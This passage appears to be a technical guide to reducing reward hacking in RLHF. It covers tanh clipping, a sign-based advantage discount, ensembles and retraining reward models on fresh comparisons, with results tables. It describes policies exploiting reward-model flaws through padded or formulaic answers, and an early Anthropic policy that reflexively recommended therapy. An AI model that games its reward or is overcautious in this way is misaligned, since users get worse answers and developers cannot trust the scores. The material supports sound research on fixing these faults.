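The first measure was a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. The second was to use a sequence-level loss instead of a token-level one. In a token-level loss, every token in the batch counts equally, so a 4,000-token response has four times as much influence as a 1,000-token one. A sequence-level loss averages within each response first, so both have the same influence. Wang and colleagues found that the sequence-level loss limited the growth in response length.

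The third technique limits extreme rewards. It normalizes each group's scores as GRPO does, then applies the function tanh, which keeps every result between −1 and 1. Suppose seven responses score between −0.2 and 0.2 with an average of zero, and the reward model mistakenly gives an eighth a score of 8. Normalization turns the 8 into 2.64, and tanh reduces that to 0.99. Tanh hardly changes the other seven rewards, which are between −0.45 and −0.30 before it is applied and between −0.42 and −0.29 afterward.

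| Techniques with the 7B reward model | Step of the best version | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, token-level loss | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| KL penalty, sequence-level loss, tanh | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

Stable training lasted almost three times as long. Adding tanh raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by two points but lowered the style-controlled score by about one and the mathematics score by two. Some of the extra training may therefore have improved style more than substance. The first row already included the KL penalty, so the table doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

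With a 72B reward model, training was stable without any of the three techniques. The best version scored 89.4 on style-controlled ArenaHard and 75.0 on AIME 2025 without them, compared with 89.1 and 73.8 with them. This test used a different, much stronger 8B policy, which may also have helped stability. Wang and colleagues recommend the techniques only when training shows signs of instability.

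### Discounting updates that a small error could reverse

In the example with the score of 8, tanh doesn't stop the faulty score from pulling the group's mean up to 1.0. The other seven responses all fall below average, so training discourages them, including the good ones.

Ono and colleagues focus on reward errors that put responses on the wrong side of their group's mean. Suppose the mean is 1.0 and a padded answer that deserves 0.8 gets 1.2. Its advantage changes from −0.2 to 0.2, so the update makes padding more likely instead of less likely. The same error on a response that deserves 2.0 only makes a correct update somewhat stronger.

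Their method estimates how easily the reward model could have made such an error. With h for a response's last hidden state and w for the reward model's output weights, the response's advantage A is w · (h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average hidden state. If the weights change by a vector of length ε, the advantage changes by at most ε times the distance between h and h̄. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero is

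Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method assumes the worst change of length ε for each response and replaces the advantage with A × (1 − ε/Δ). For two responses with the same advantage and an ε of 0.1, this gives:

| Response | Advantage | Distance from h̄ | Δ | Advantage after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the group | 0.6 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| Unusual | 0.6 | 10 | 0.06 | −0.4 |

Training still encourages the first response but now discourages the second. Ono and colleagues expect verbose or formulaic answers that exploit the reward model to be unusual in this sense. The method also encourages some responses that scored slightly below average. It sets ε for each batch so that a chosen share of the updates reverse, which was 40% in one set of runs.

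The next table gives win rates against reference answers, according to the gold model. Ordinary training used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The fourth column shows the best of three other methods, one of which was the three-model ensemble.

| Task and policy | Before RL | Ordinary training | Best other method | Sign method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
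| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The sign method had the best result in five of the six tests. On general instructions, ordinary training made both policies worse, while the sign method improved them. It added almost no time per training step. For the Pythia 1B policy, the sign method gave a higher gold reward than ordinary training did at its best point, so it did more than end training early. It doesn't replace the KL penalty, though, because with a KL coefficient of 0.001 the gold reward collapsed with or without the sign method.

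The gains shrank as the reward model's training data grew. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method by the gold model's win rate, which a developer without a gold model can't do. The calculation requires a reward model with accessible hidden states and a single linear output layer, so it doesn't apply directly to generative reward models. A reward model trained on labels with consistent errors can be confidently wrong and still have a Δ large enough to pass this check.

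### Retraining on fresh comparisons

All of these techniques rely on what the reward model has already learned, but new comparisons can teach it about the responses the policy writes now. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found that unfamiliar responses lowered reward models' accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. A developer can therefore start by sampling new responses to the existing prompts and having people compare those responses.

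About once a week, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policies, added these comparisons to the existing data, and trained new reward models and then new policies. To keep the responses varied, they collected comparisons from several saved versions of the policy at once.

One experiment separated the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data by training two 52B policies with the same settings but different reward models. The first reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses. The second learned from the same number of comparisons, about a third each from early models, best-of-n selection and the retrained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

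The comparisons also become harder as the policy improves. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with 74% of labels on early responses, 70% on best-of-n responses and 67% on responses from retrained policies.

Meta followed a similar weekly schedule and trained five successive versions of its chat model. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it doesn't see the newest policy's responses, but gives no figures for this effect. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons came to about 101,000 a week, or about 5,000 hours and $100,000 a week at the rough estimate of three minutes and $1 per comparison. Anthropic collected only about 22,000 comparisons in total from its retrained policies, so a useful update can cost far less.

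Repeated training can also make a model worse at some tasks. When Meta trained the third version of its model only on responses from the second, the model became worse at writing rhyming poems. Including the best responses from all earlier versions largely solved the problem.

Fresh comparisons also need to include good replies. Some of Anthropic's early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the preference data, but their helpfulness scores had not. More red-teaming data would not have helped much, because red-teaming conversations continued from the more harmful reply and rarely contained an excellent one. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

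### Matching the remedy to the fault

A small labeling test can help a developer choose among these remedies. The developer collects 200 prompts on which the reward model scores the latest policy's response well above an earlier version's. A second reward model with different pretraining compares the two responses to each prompt, then ordinary labelers compare them, and then people with time and tools to check the claims do the same.

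| Second reward model prefers | Ordinary labelers prefer | Careful checkers prefer | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier response | Earlier response | Earlier response | Noise in the first reward model |
| Latest response | Earlier response | Earlier response | Missing coverage |
| Latest response | Latest response | Earlier response | Bias shared by the labels |

If all three prefer the latest response, the policy has probably improved and the judge that raised the alarm may be wrong.

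Ensembles and the sign method work best against noise. A larger reward model also helps, and NVIDIA's techniques can keep training stable in the meantime. For missing coverage, the most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons that include the feature the policy is exploiting. The rise in lists looks like a coverage problem, because lists were equally common in preferred and rejected responses.

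A bias that the preference labels share is the hardest to fix. An ensemble of reward models preserves it, a larger reward model may learn it more accurately, and new labels from the same people will repeat it. The developer has to change the labeling process, for example by giving labelers search tools or having someone other than the prompt's author judge the replies.
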